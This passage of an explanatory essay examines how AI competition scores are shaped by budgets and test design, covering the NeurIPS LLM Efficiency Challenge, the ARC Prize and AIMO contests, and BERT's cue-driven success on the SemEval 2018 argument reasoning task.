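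Percent Technology's slides describe five versions of its data. The second would have needed 30 hours of training, so the team cut it. The third included text written by GPT-4 and improved the overall score, but the team then removed everything a language model had written. The final mixture drew on five of the six public tasks and contained ten copies of LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully written examples. The slides give the mixture's size as 24K, probably a slip, since the team's Hugging Face page, Percent BFD, lists 247,000 rows.

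Teams evidently understood the data rules differently. Jindal and colleagues left MMLU out of their training data because they thought the rules forbade it, while Percent Technology trained on part of it and won. *LLM evaluation at scale with the NeurIPS Large Language Model Efficiency Challenge*, by the evaluators at Mozilla.ai, states that training on data from the public tasks was acceptable because the models would later be tested on hidden tasks.

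### Changes in rank and the evidence of overfitting

A team can raise its public score by making the model better at reasoning, or by teaching it the topics and answer formats of the public tasks. The second method gives little help on tasks nobody prepared for, so a model that ranks high mainly because of it should drop in the rankings when it is scored on the hidden tasks.

Many entries changed rank between the public and hidden tasks, with Birbal rising from 20th to first. Saroufim and colleagues found that public and hidden scores had a correlation of −0.08 in the 4090 track and 0.18 in the A100 track, so public scores were almost useless for predicting hidden ones. Some entries with good public results did no better than chance on some hidden tasks, and neither winner had the highest public score.

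The organisers attribute this to overfitting in their abstract, but their discussion allows for a second explanation, that the two groups of tasks test different skills. The runner-up to Birbal, for example, had the best public score of the top three but got only 47% on corr2cause, a yes-or-no task. Untuned Mistral-7B got 46%, so the runner-up's near-chance score doesn't mean that fine-tuning damaged the model, which may never have had the skill.

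Other features of the contest would also have weakened the correlation:

- The public stage used 600 questions for six tasks. If they were evenly divided, each task had 100, and an accuracy of 60% would have a standard error of about five points.
- Only about half of the entries went on to the hidden tasks. Removing the weakest narrows the range of public scores, which makes any relationship harder to see.
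- Models had 300 minutes for the 600 public questions but 600 minutes for 5,000 hidden ones, so the time per question fell from 30 seconds to about 7. Unanswered questions scored zero. A slow model could drop in rank without being any worse at the tasks, although the top models all finished in time.

Scores for the untuned base models on both groups of tasks would help separate these explanations. If base models that did well on the public tasks also did well on the hidden ones, and this relationship disappeared after fine-tuning, overfitting would be the likely cause. Another approach is to write new questions for the same task. Saroufim and colleagues cite a study that did this for GSM8K and found that some popular models had overfitted to the original questions.

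Hidden tasks can't expose every kind of adaptation. The organisers scored both stages with HELM, Stanford's evaluation software, which also alters questions, partly to check whether a model still answers correctly. *Submission for the NeurIPS Large Language Model Efficiency Challenge*, by Agarwal, Deshpande and colleagues, describes how the second-placed A100 team added questions altered in HELM's way to its training data. This could have made the model more robust in general or only better at handling HELM's alterations, and either would improve its results on a hidden task scored with HELM.

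### Computation that the budget did not count

The rules equalised the final training run within each track. The organisers estimated that a run of about 20 hours cost $7 on a rented 4090 and $20 on an A100. Equalising the run at such a low cost is an achievement for a contest meant to let people without large budgets take part, but the run is only the last step in making these models.

Most of the computation behind an entry went into pretraining its base model. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives about 8.4 × 10²³ operations for training Llama 2 70B on two trillion tokens. At its theoretical maximum of 312 trillion operations per second, an A100 performs 2.7 × 10¹⁹ in a day. Pretraining therefore took the equivalent of at least 31,000 contest days, or 85 years on one card. Every team could download the same approved models, but the amount of pretraining behind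 an entry depended on which model the team chose. That choice depended partly on timing, since Mistral-7B was released only during the contest.

Earlier experiments didn't count either. Percent Technology compared four base models, and its Hugging Face page lists seven trained models. Park and colleagues compared five base models and tested several mixtures of data, at 50 questions per test, so some of their choices rested on a difference of one answer. Teams could also send up to three entries a day to a practice leaderboard for the public tasks. The organisers tried to reduce the inequality by offering 25 teams $500 in cloud credits for experiments, according to the LLM Efficiency Challenge repository. At the organisers' rental prices, that would pay for about twenty full-length A100 runs, while a company could afford hundreds.

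The work that went into the data was the third thing left uncounted. In *LLM Fine-tuning Challenge at NeurIPS*, Schuurmans and Ginn understood the rules to mean that generating data with an approved model had to fit within the 24 hours. But people had written much of the existing data long before the contest, and the published limit applied to fine-tuning, not to work such as Birbal's tests on 463 tasks or the hours spent sorting them.

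### How later contests changed the limits

Contests since 2023 have dealt with some of these problems by fixing more of the process. In DCVLR, a NeurIPS contest that ran from June to October 2025, teams submitted only data, up to 10,000 examples for training a model to reason about images. The organisers then trained the same model on each team's examples and tested it. Differences in score therefore came from the data, apart from random variation between training runs. *Data-Efficient Curation for Multimodal Reasoning under Fixed Training Protocols* (2026) used this set-up to compare methods of selection, which was not possible with the 2023 entries. With the number of examples held equal, the largest gains came from starting with a source that suited the test and keeping questions that were difficult for the model. The rules still allowed any method of producing the examples, so they did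 not limit the computation used to make or filter them.

OpenAI's Parameter Golf, held in 2026, removed the advantage of a pretrained base model. The paper *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports that the training code and compressed model together had to fit into 16 MB, and that training could take at most ten minutes on eight H100 GPUs. The score was the average number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower was better. OpenAI's terms also fixed the training data.

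Ten minutes on eight GPUs is just 80 GPU-minutes, but this limit also applied only to the final run. The contest's FAQ on Mintlify does not restrict the hardware used for development, and OpenAI sponsored $1 million in computing credits to widen access. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that the vast majority of entrants mentioned using coding agents, AI programs that write and test code. These sped up experiments and let more people take part, but the ten-minute limit did not count the agents' computation.

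## The ARC Prize and the AI Mathematical Olympiad: the same problems under different compute budgets

The ARC Prize and the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize are competitions in solving unfamiliar problems on a small computing budget. Both run on Kaggle, Google's website for data-science competitions, where each entry tries to solve hidden problems on a fixed machine without internet access. Unlike the NeurIPS challenge, which limited training, they limit how long a finished system may take to answer. Their organisers have also tested commercial models with far more computation, sometimes on the same problems and sometimes on similar ones.

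The ARC Prize uses visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet first published in 2019. The AIMO Prize, which the trading firm XTX Markets supports, uses problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the best-known contest for secondary-school students.

### How an ARC puzzle works

An ARC puzzle, or task, has two or more demonstration pairs and at least one test input. Each pair consists of an input grid and an output grid, up to 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours. The solver has to work out the rule from the pairs and draw the output for the test input, and gets two attempts. A simple task might look like this:

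- In the first pair, a black grid has a large green rectangle on the left and a single magenta cell on the right. In the output, the single cell is gone and the rectangle is magenta.
- In the second pair, a large blue cross is on the right and a small yellow square on the left. The output has only the cross, now yellow.
- The test input has a large red ring at the top and a short orange line at the bottom.

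The answer is an orange ring in the same place. The first pair alone could also mean that the left-hand shape takes the colour of the right-hand one, but the second pair rules that out.

Every task has a different rule. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that the tasks require no language or specialist knowledge, only concepts that children usually acquire before age four, such as objects and simple counting. For ARC-AGI-2, the harder version released in 2025, the organisers kept only tasks that at least two members of the public had solved. Up to ten people tried each task, so a typical person wouldn't necessarily solve them all.

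ARC-AGI-2 has two hidden test sets of 120 tasks each. Scores on the private set determine the prizes, and only offline Kaggle entries run on it. Scores on the semi-private set determine the Kaggle standings during the contest. The organisers also use the semi-private set to test commercial models for a separate leaderboard without the Kaggle limits. These tests send the tasks to the companies' servers, so the tasks could leak.

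### What the Kaggle budget buys

The 2025 rules gave each entry a machine with four L4 graphics cards, twice the computing power of 2024. The competition page from ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the contest, puts the cost at about $50 per run. A run covers both hidden sets, according to Case and Danger in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, which makes 240 tasks at about 21 cents each. This fits the 20 cents that the organisers report for the 2025 winner. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page instead describes the budget as $50 for 120 tasks, which would be 42 cents each.

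The later limits appear in two entrants' papers. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, gives those for the 2026 ARC contests, and Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, gives those for the third AIMO contest:

| Contest | Machine | Time limit | Problems per run | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, 2026 | Four L4 cards | 12 hours | 240 | 3 minutes |
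| ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | One RTX PRO 6000 | 9 hours | A set of games | Varies |
| AIMO 3, 2026 | One H100 | 5 hours | 50 | 6 minutes |

ARC prize-winners must also publish their code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. Since 2025 they have had to do so before learning their official private score, so a team can't see its result and then decide to keep its method secret.

### OpenAI's o3 at two levels of compute

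In December 2024 ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the puzzles. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports o3's scores on the same 100 semi-private tasks at two compute settings. With six samples (separate attempts) per task, o3 scored 75.7% at about $26 per task. With 1,024 samples, it scored 87.5% at $4,560 per task. The second setting used about 172 times as much computation and roughly halved the failure rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task.

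The dollar figures are estimates, which ARC Prize has revised using the price of a later model, but the ratio between them is sound. Only the cheaper result qualified for the public leaderboard, which limited spending to $10,000 per run.

GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without this kind of reasoning, had scored 5%. Even the cheaper o3 result was a large improvement, and ARC Prize called it a genuine breakthrough. However, OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. Customers also could not buy the tested system. ARC Prize's *analyzing o3 with arc agi* explains that the o3 released in April 2025 was a different model that used less computation when answering.

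A large ensemble of low-compute Kaggle entries had meanwhile reached 81% on the private ARC-AGI-1 set, which is between o3's two scores, although those scores were on different tasks.

### The 2025 prize and the commercial leaderboard

ARC-AGI-2 was much harder for the systems of the time. The 2025 winner, NVARC, solved 24.03% of the private tasks. The results post from ARC Prize (2025) reports this alongside much higher scores from commercial systems. The table also includes the 2026 winner, with its score taken from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

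| System | Date | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, Kaggle winner | 2025 | 24.03% | $0.20 | Private |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 31% | $0.81 | Semi-private |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 | Semi-private |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 2025 | 54% | $31 | Semi-private |
| Fields Model, Kaggle winner | 2026 | 91.25% | About $0.21, at the 2025 value of the machine | Private |

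The two Gemini rows are the cleanest comparison because they use the same model and tasks. Poetiq's software is a harness, the program around a model that writes its prompts, stores its notes and acts on its output. It runs a refinement loop, in which the model proposes a solution, checks it and tries again. ARC suits this method because the loop can test a candidate rule on the demonstration pairs, whose outputs are known. The loop raised the score by 23 points and the cost by about $30 per task, or roughly $130 for each additional task solved.

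The gap between NVARC and the commercial models is less exact, because NVARC's official score comes from the private set rather than the semi-private one. A difference in difficulty between the two sets or a leak of the semi-private tasks would affect it. Neither seems likely to explain a 30-point gap between NVARC and Poetiq, but the seven-point gap between NVARC and plain Gemini is less certain.

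Comparing semi-private scores avoids the problem. Case and Danger built AlexNot, a program without neural networks that searches for short rules, and combined it with NVARC's system to score 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. If the leaderboard still used the 2025 semi-private tasks, the combined system matched Gemini 3 Pro at about a quarter of the cost. They also report that AlexNot alone scored 13.33% at $0.000035 per task, which they call "on par with" the leading private scores of 2025. This comparison is weaker than the one for the combined system because AlexNot's score comes from the public evaluation tasks, which any developer can study.

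Hidden tasks don't fully prevent preparation, either. Chollet and colleagues sent Gemini 3 the grids as arrays of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the usual ARC colours. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC material. Chollet and colleagues think this helps models on the hidden tasks, because the public and hidden tasks are so similar, but they can't say by how much.

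### 2026: the same machine and a much higher score

A year later, four Kaggle teams passed the Grand Prize threshold of 85% on the private set. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also names Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, as the winner. The machine still had four L4 GPUs, so the rise from 24% to 91% came mainly from better models and methods. Even a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard, according to Faisal.

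Frieder's entry fit a reduced version of an open 176-billion-parameter model into the budget and scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the full model would take up 352 GB, while four L4 cards have 96 GB in total. Frieder removed some of the model's experts (parts of the network it uses selectively) and stored the rest at three bits per parameter. At three bits, even the full model would need only about 66 GB. Several agents then wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another agent inspected and revised their answers. Frieder credits the result to many such choices rather than to any single one.

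The organisers had not expected this. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that reaching 85% accuracy was mainly an engineering problem, but that reaching it efficiently would take new science and ideas. What Frieder describes seems closer to a great deal of engineering on top of a better open model. Other teams may have relied more on new ideas.

### ARC-AGI-3: when more money buys less

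The third version of ARC, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. An agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with a baseline from people who had never played the game. An agent scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the baseline.

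The best verified score from a commercial model was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter". According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness passes on only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next, and compresses the conversation when it gets long.

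The higher-scoring run also cost less, at $18,817 against $26,098. Within the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. Cost is a poor measure of reasoning effort because a model that does more reasoning before each move can finish a game in fewer moves, and each move requires another call to the model.

By December the scores on the semi-private leaderboard were higher still, but they depended just as much on the harness:

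| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported by Faisal |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Gemini is 20 points behind Astra with the standard harness and 2.5 points behind with the adapter. The adapter is closer to how customers can use the models, so its figure is more useful to a company that wants to know how well an agent might perform. A researcher comparing models across companies has good reason to prefer the standard harness, which gives every model the same simple memory.

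The headline of Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) goes too far. The adapter lets a model keep its own reasoning but doesn't give it the rules of any game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same two features in tests of the older GPT-5.6, whose score tripled. Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 had scored 13.33% on the public games under the official harness, and three times that is only about 40%. Astra scored 99.9% on different games, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the newer model also mattered a great deal.

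Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest on Kaggle with 72.56%. The team had also won the June milestone prize with a small open model that plays by writing and running code (ARC Prize, 2026). Its final entry scored slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%, despite running on one graphics card for at most nine hours. The higher score doesn't show that it plays better, because the Kaggle contest and the commercial leaderboard use different hidden games. Kaggle teams also design their own harnesses, so the adapter scores are at least as relevant a comparison.

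### Three editions of the AIMO Prize

AIMO entries answer each problem with a single number, which a program can mark. The first edition, in 2024, drew 1,161 teams, according to PR Newswire's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024). Each edition has used new problems, so the scores Nitarach collected in this table don't measure progress on a fixed scale.

| Edition | Result | Attempts per problem | Method |
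|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2024 | Winner, 29 of 50 | 48 | Many attempts and a vote |
| Second, 2025 | Winner, 34 of 50 | 64 | Training on 540,000 problems, and GenSelect to choose among solutions |
| Third, 2026 | Top of the leaderboard in April, 46 of 50 | – | – |
| Third, 2026 | Nitarach's best run, 42 of 50 | 8 | An unmodified open model and a vote |

In March 2025, the organisers and OpenAI evaluated commercial models on the second edition's problems, using more computation than Kaggle allows. Nitarach reports that the models solved all 50 "with sufficient compute", while the best open-source score on Kaggle was 34.

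The experiment changed both the model and the budget, so it can't show how much of the 16-problem difference came from each. Nitarach doesn't give the amount of computation or the number of attempts. It also matters whether the models had to settle on one answer per problem, because solving a problem in at least one of many attempts is much easier. The scores may also come from different sets of 50 problems. NVIDIA's *Math Test?*, an account of the winning team, describes nightly five-hour runs on a "sample set", while Kaggle usually decides the final rankings on other problems. These uncertainties don't make it plausible that 34 was close to the most AI could do at the time.

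For the third edition, Nitarach ran gpt-oss-120b, a free OpenAI model with 117 billion parameters, on the contest's single H100 without training it further. The system divided the remaining time equally among the remaining problems, made eight attempts at each problem in parallel and took a vote that gave more weight to confident attempts. Over 21 runs it averaged 39.3 out of 50, which is above the previous edition's winning score of 34 but below the commercial models' perfect score on that edition. However, the problems were different, and the H100 is far more powerful than the L4.

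### Why repeated attempts help

Repeated sampling is the simplest way to turn more computation into a higher score. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Attempts | p = 0.02 | p = 0.10 | p = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
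| 1 | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| 8 | 15% | 57% | 99.6% |
| 64 | 73% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

More attempts help most on problems that a model can solve but rarely does, and do not help on problems it cannot solve at all.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, so using an average success rate across problems for p gives the wrong answer. Suppose a model solves half the problems in a contest 90% of the time and the other half never. Its average success rate is 45%, and putting that into the formula gives 99% of the problems solved within eight attempts. The real figure is 50%. The AIMO results show a milder version of this. In Nitarach's runs, 69% of gpt-oss-120b's attempts succeeded, and with p = 0.69 twenty attempts should solve practically every problem. In the organisers' own test, 20 attempts produced at least one correct answer on about 45.5 of the 50 private problems, or 91%, and 100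 attempts did so on about 49.

### Finding the right answer is not enough

A contest entry must still choose which answer to submit. Suppose eight attempts at a problem produce 112 four times, 336 three times and 7 once. If 336 is correct, the system has found the answer, but majority voting would select 112.

Whether voting helps depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose there are only two possible answers and each attempt is right 60% of the time. A vote among nine attempts is right 73% of the time, and a vote among 25 is right 85% of the time. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 27% and 15%, so extra computation makes the system more likely to submit the wrong answer. An answer that appears in only 30% of attempts can still win the vote if the wrong answers are all different.

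Nitarach calls the resulting shortfall "selection loss" and puts it at six points, measured from the best run's score of 42 to the 45.5 problems solved in at least one of 20 attempts. That difference is actually 3.5 points, and six is about the difference between 45.5 and the average run's score of 39.3. Both figures are rough because the 45.5 comes from 20 attempts on the private set, whereas the leaderboard runs used eight attempts on other problems.

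Under a fixed time limit, extra attempts also leave less time for each one. When Nitarach raised the number of attempts by a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, from eight to 32, the share of correct attempts fell from 61% to 52% and the score fell from 31 to 26. With eight attempts each, the larger model scored eight points more than the smaller one. Of the changes tested, choosing a better model that still fitted on the card made the most difference.

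Giving the eight attempts different instructions, in the hope that they would make different mistakes, didn't help. Nitarach attributes this to the attempts already being uncorrelated, since all 19 measured correlations were negative. But the paper's formula gives −1/(N − 1) for any problem on which some of N attempts succeed and some fail, so with eight attempts the result is always −0.143. The scores show that the varied instructions failed, but the correlations can't explain why.

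Selecting an answer is much easier when there is a reliable way to check it. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes a workflow in which a model solves, reviews and revises over several sessions. For formal mathematics, a program called Lean checks every proof, so the system can keep trying until one passes. On one benchmark, the workflow proved 251 of 304 problems, compared with 112 in GPT-5.6's official result. ARC's demonstration pairs provide a weaker check. A program that fails on them must be wrong, but one that passes may still have the wrong rule, like the left-and-right rule that fitted the first pair of the sample puzzle.

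Selection can also rely on information that a real test would not provide. Zeng and colleagues report about 99% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. After the first model had played, they reran every game with a score below 80 using another model and kept the higher score. Their harness clearly helps, but an entrant in a hidden test couldn't select results this way because they wouldn't see the score for each game.

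### The case for tight budgets

Without a compute limit, a team can raise its score by making more attempts, as o3's two results show. Giving every entry the same machine and hours removes this advantage during testing and makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the systems. It also lets an individual compete with a company. But the limits didn't cover training, and the second AIMO winner was a team from NVIDIA that had trained its model on 540,000 problems.

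The strongest practical argument is openness. Entries run offline, so the private problems never reach an outside company. Winners also publish their code, which lets other teams build on it, as NVARC did with the 2024 winning system. AIMO went further in June 2026 with a contest that allows only "fully open" models from three families: OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus (AIMO Prize, 2026). The contest has six Olympiad-style problems, and experts grade the proofs.

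ARC Prize also considers efficiency part of intelligence. Chollet defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire new skills efficiently, and the leaderboard plots score against cost for that reason. His definition is a less convincing argument for a limit in dollars. Storing a model at three bits per parameter makes it much cheaper to run, but doesn't help it learn a rule from fewer examples. Counting actions, as ARC-AGI-3 does, comes closer to measuring the efficiency Chollet means, because an agent that understands a new game sooner wastes fewer moves.

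### Why a budgeted score is not a ceiling

A Kaggle score shows what a particular group of teams achieved with certain models, on one machine, by one date. In late 2025 the ARC-AGI-2 winner scored 24%, at least 30 points below what AI could do at the time, since a commercial model with a harness scored 54%. The 2026 winner showed that a score above 24% was possible on the Kaggle machine too.

Open models also do much better without the Kaggle limits. In *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, the open model Kimi K3 got full marks on the 2026 IMO problems with the multi-session workflow. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes an open system that entered the 2026 competition. It used a lot of computation but no external tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Neither result is comparable with an AIMO score, because the IMO has six problems that require full proofs,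 while AIMO has 50 with numerical answers.

High scores also need careful interpretation. ARC Prize wrote in 2024 that passing its test would not amount to general intelligence, and that o3 still failed some very easy tasks. Now that Kaggle entries have passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 and a commercial model has reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, the organisers are preparing a fourth version for early 2027. According to Faisal, its tasks will require systems to create new ideas rather than apply known ones.

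## Argument comprehension at SemEval 2018: a high score without the ability

A tight budget can make a contest score understate what AI can do, but scores can also overstate it. A year after a 2018 contest on understanding arguments, a language model scored almost as well as untrained people on the contest's test set. Most or all of that success came from accidental patterns in how the answers were worded.

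### Choosing the missing assumption

Most arguments leave something unsaid. The unstated assumption that connects a reason to a claim is called a warrant. Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018), in *SemEval-2018 Task 12*, describe a contest in which systems had to pick the right warrant from two. One of the test problems was:

- Topic: Is Google a harmful monopoly?
- Reason: People can choose not to use Google.
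- Claim: Google is not a harmful monopoly.
- First warrant: Other search engines don't redirect to Google.
- Second warrant: All other search engines redirect to Google.

The first warrant is correct. If other search engines are separate from Google, people can avoid it, which supports the claim. With the second warrant, the same reason would support the opposite claim.

The organisers built the problems from readers' comments on 188 *New York Times* debates. They turned each debate's question into two opposing claims. Paid workers decided which claim a comment supported and summarised the reasons it gave. For each reason, workers then wrote a warrant that made the reason support the opposite claim, and changed as few words as possible to make a warrant for the original claim. For the claim that declawing cats should be illegal, because cats need their claws for defence, the wrong warrant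 was "most house cats don't face enemies" and the right one was "most house cats face enemies".

This produced 1,970 problems: 1,210 for training, 316 for development and 444 for the test. The test problems all came from debates in 2017 and the training problems from 2015 or earlier, so systems couldn't rely on having seen the same debates.

Twenty-one systems took part. The baseline, a random guess for each problem, happened to get 52.7% right. The winner, GIST, scored 71.2% and the runner-up 60.6%. Only the top three were significantly better than the baseline. Choi and Lee (2018), in *GIST at SemEval-2018 Task 12*, credit transfer learning. They first trained part of their system on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

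People did better. In *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017) gave ten problems each to 173 people, who averaged 79.8%. Those with extensive training in logic or argumentation averaged 90.9%.

### Words that gave away the answer

The organisers noticed a flaw when they analysed the results. In the 32 test problems that every system solved, the correct warrant contained a negation, such as "not" or "can't", whereas in the 13 that no system solved, the negation tended to be in the wrong warrant. Habernal and colleagues trace the pattern to how the workers wrote the warrants, since adding "not" is often the easiest way to reverse a sentence.

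Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, followed up on BERT's surprisingly good performance on the task. They trained the larger version of BERT 20 times from different random starting points. The best run scored 77.0%, three points below the average untrained person. The median was 71.2%, about the same as GIST's score, and in five runs the model hardly learned anything.

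They measured how much a system could gain from a cue, such as the word "not", with three quantities:

- Applicability, α, is the number of problems in which the cue occurs in exactly one of the two warrants.
- Productivity, π, is the share of those problems in which the warrant with the cue is correct.
- Coverage, ξ, is α divided by the total number of problems.

Suppose that in six of ten problems, "not" occurs in only one of the two warrants, and that warrant is correct in four of the six. The productivity (π) of "not" is then 4/6, or 67%, and its coverage (ξ) is 6/10, or 60%. A program that picks the warrant with "not" in those six problems and guesses on the other four will get about 4 + 2 = 6 right. In general, its expected accuracy is πξ + (1 − ξ)/2. The last column below shows the result of this formula for Niven and Kao's figures for "not".

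| Problems | Productivity | Coverage | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 65% | 66% | 60% |
| Development | 62% | 44% | 55% |
| Test | 52% | 77% | 52% |

"Not" was a strong hint in the training problems but almost useless in the test, so it can't explain a score of 77% by itself. Niven and Kao found many other cues, including "is", "do", "are" and "will not". They also found that BERT relied less on "not" than simpler models did, and had apparently learned when to ignore it. Counting words shows that shortcuts existed, but finding out how high BERT could score using them required an experiment.

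### Hiding the argument from the model

A partial-input baseline is a system that receives only part of each problem. If the missing part is essential and the score stays high, the data must contain a shortcut. Niven and Kao trained and tested BERT on the warrants alone, and then on the warrants with either the reason or the claim.

| What BERT saw | Median | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Reason, claim and warrants | 71.2% | 77.0% |
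| Warrants only | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| Reason and warrants | 57.4% | 75.0% |
| Claim and warrants | 50.3% | 73.2% |

A system given only the warrants has no argument to complete, yet the best such run matched the contest's winning score. It scored 21 points above chance, compared with 27 for the best run given the full input.

Niven and Kao attribute the other six points to the reason, which added four, and the claim, which added two. They conclude that cues account for BERT's entire score. The sum is weaker evidence than it looks, because it uses only the best runs and gains from separate experiments need not add up. The medians fell when BERT saw the reason or the claim as well as the warrants. The table therefore doesn't rule out a little real comprehension in the full system.

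The paper that introduced the task already contained a sign of the problem. Habernal and colleagues had tried a simple language model that chose whichever warrant was less probable as English, reasoning that the correct warrant, being a rewritten sentence, might be slightly less coherent. The program ignored the reason and the claim but got 61.7% of the development problems right, although only 50.0% of the test problems. A system trained on the warrants alone would have been a more informative official baseline than random guessing.

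Other tasks have had similar weaknesses. In SWAG, a test of common sense, a system chooses the most plausible of four endings to a scene. People wrote the correct endings, and a language model helped produce the wrong ones. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) therefore includes a test that gives BERT only the endings.

### Reversing the claims

An adversarial test set contains problems designed to make a suspected shortcut fail. The organisers had suggested one for this task, and Niven and Kao built it. They kept every problem and added a copy with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. In the Google problem, the reason stays the same and the rest changes as follows (with the warrants shortened):

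| | Original | Reversed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly | Google is a harmful monopoly |
| Correct warrant | Other search engines do not redirect | All other search engines redirect |
| Wrong warrant | All other search engines redirect | Other search engines do not redirect |

Both copies contain the same two warrants, but a different one is correct in each. A word that points to the right answer in one copy points to the wrong answer in the other, so its productivity is exactly 50%. A system that ignores the claim will choose the same warrant both times and get one of the two right.

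Some cues can survive the reversal. In the Google example, a system could solve both copies by choosing a warrant with "not" when the claim contains "not", and the other warrant when it doesn't. Niven and Kao found that BERT did score above chance when they trained it on reversed problems too, and they attribute this to such combinations of claim and warrant. For their main experiment they trained BERT on the original problems and used the adversarial ones only for validation and testing. (One table caption describes the training set as adversarial as well, but the text and a footnote contradict it.)

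BERT's best score fell from 77.0% to 53.3%, and its median from 71.2% to 50.5%. The topics, reasons and warrants were the same as before, so the drop can't be due to unfamiliar material, as it might be when an EvaHan system is tested on a new book.

BERT's 77% was a correctly computed score on those 444 problems, but it does not show that BERT understood arguments, since a system could do nearly as well without seeing an argument. GIST's winning score is open to the same doubt. Niven and Kao recommended testing GIST and other earlier systems on the adversarial set, but did not report results for them.

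### How much the failure proves

Niven and Kao write that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is nearly true of the systems they trained, but their results are weaker evidence of what BERT could learn. In the original training problems, a system could often find the answer either by reasoning or by using cues, and nothing in the training favoured reasoning. A system that learned the cues was bound to fail once they stopped working.

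One way to separate the two is to skip the training. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, joined the reason, a warrant and the claim into one text and measured how probable a model found it. For a text of n words, the score was

(1/n) × Σ log P(wₖ | the words around wₖ),

where the sum runs over all the words. (For models that read from left to right, only the earlier words count.) The warrant with the higher-scoring text was the model's answer.

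| Model, without training on the task | Original problems | Adversarial version |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 47.7% | 51.7% |
| XLNet-large | 56.3% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 54.3% | 59.9% |

RoBERTa's 59.9% suggests a slight ability that the BERT experiment could not have revealed, though a leftover link between claims and warrants might also explain it. All nine models that Zhou and colleagues tested did better on the adversarial version, probably because the correct warrants in the original problems were often the less natural sentences, which put models that choose the more probable text at a disadvantage. Reversing the claims cancelled that disadvantage along with the helpful cues.

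It is also unclear how well people would do on the reversed copies. The workers rated each alternative warrant from 0 to 2 for how logical it was, and the organisers kept those averaging at least 0.68, so some of the reversed arguments may be weak. Zhou and colleagues list human accuracy as 90.9% on both versions, but the original study reported that figure for people with extensive training, and it is probably not a new measurement.

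Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, cites Niven and Kao among the studies that exposed inflated claims about language models, but warns against the opposite mistake of treating an old model's failures as limits of current ones. His main example is a 2017 attack that fooled reading-comprehension systems, but not people, by adding text to the passages. On the harder of the attack's two versions, the best system in the original study had an F1 of 39. By 2019 XLNet had reached 69, but researchers kept citing the 2017 result as evidence about current systems.

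Bowman also objects to test sets made up only of questions that a particular model got wrong. That model scores zero by design, however capable it is, and similar models will also do badly. This objection doesn't apply to Niven and Kao's test, because they reversed every problem whether or not BERT had solved it.

### How newer models do

Much larger language models now do well on the original task. Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026), in *ArgBench*, tested several of them on 46 argumentation tasks, including this one. They report macro F1, which should be close to accuracy here if the two answers are about equally common.

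| Model | No examples | Four examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-22B | 0.652 | 0.779 | 0.753 |
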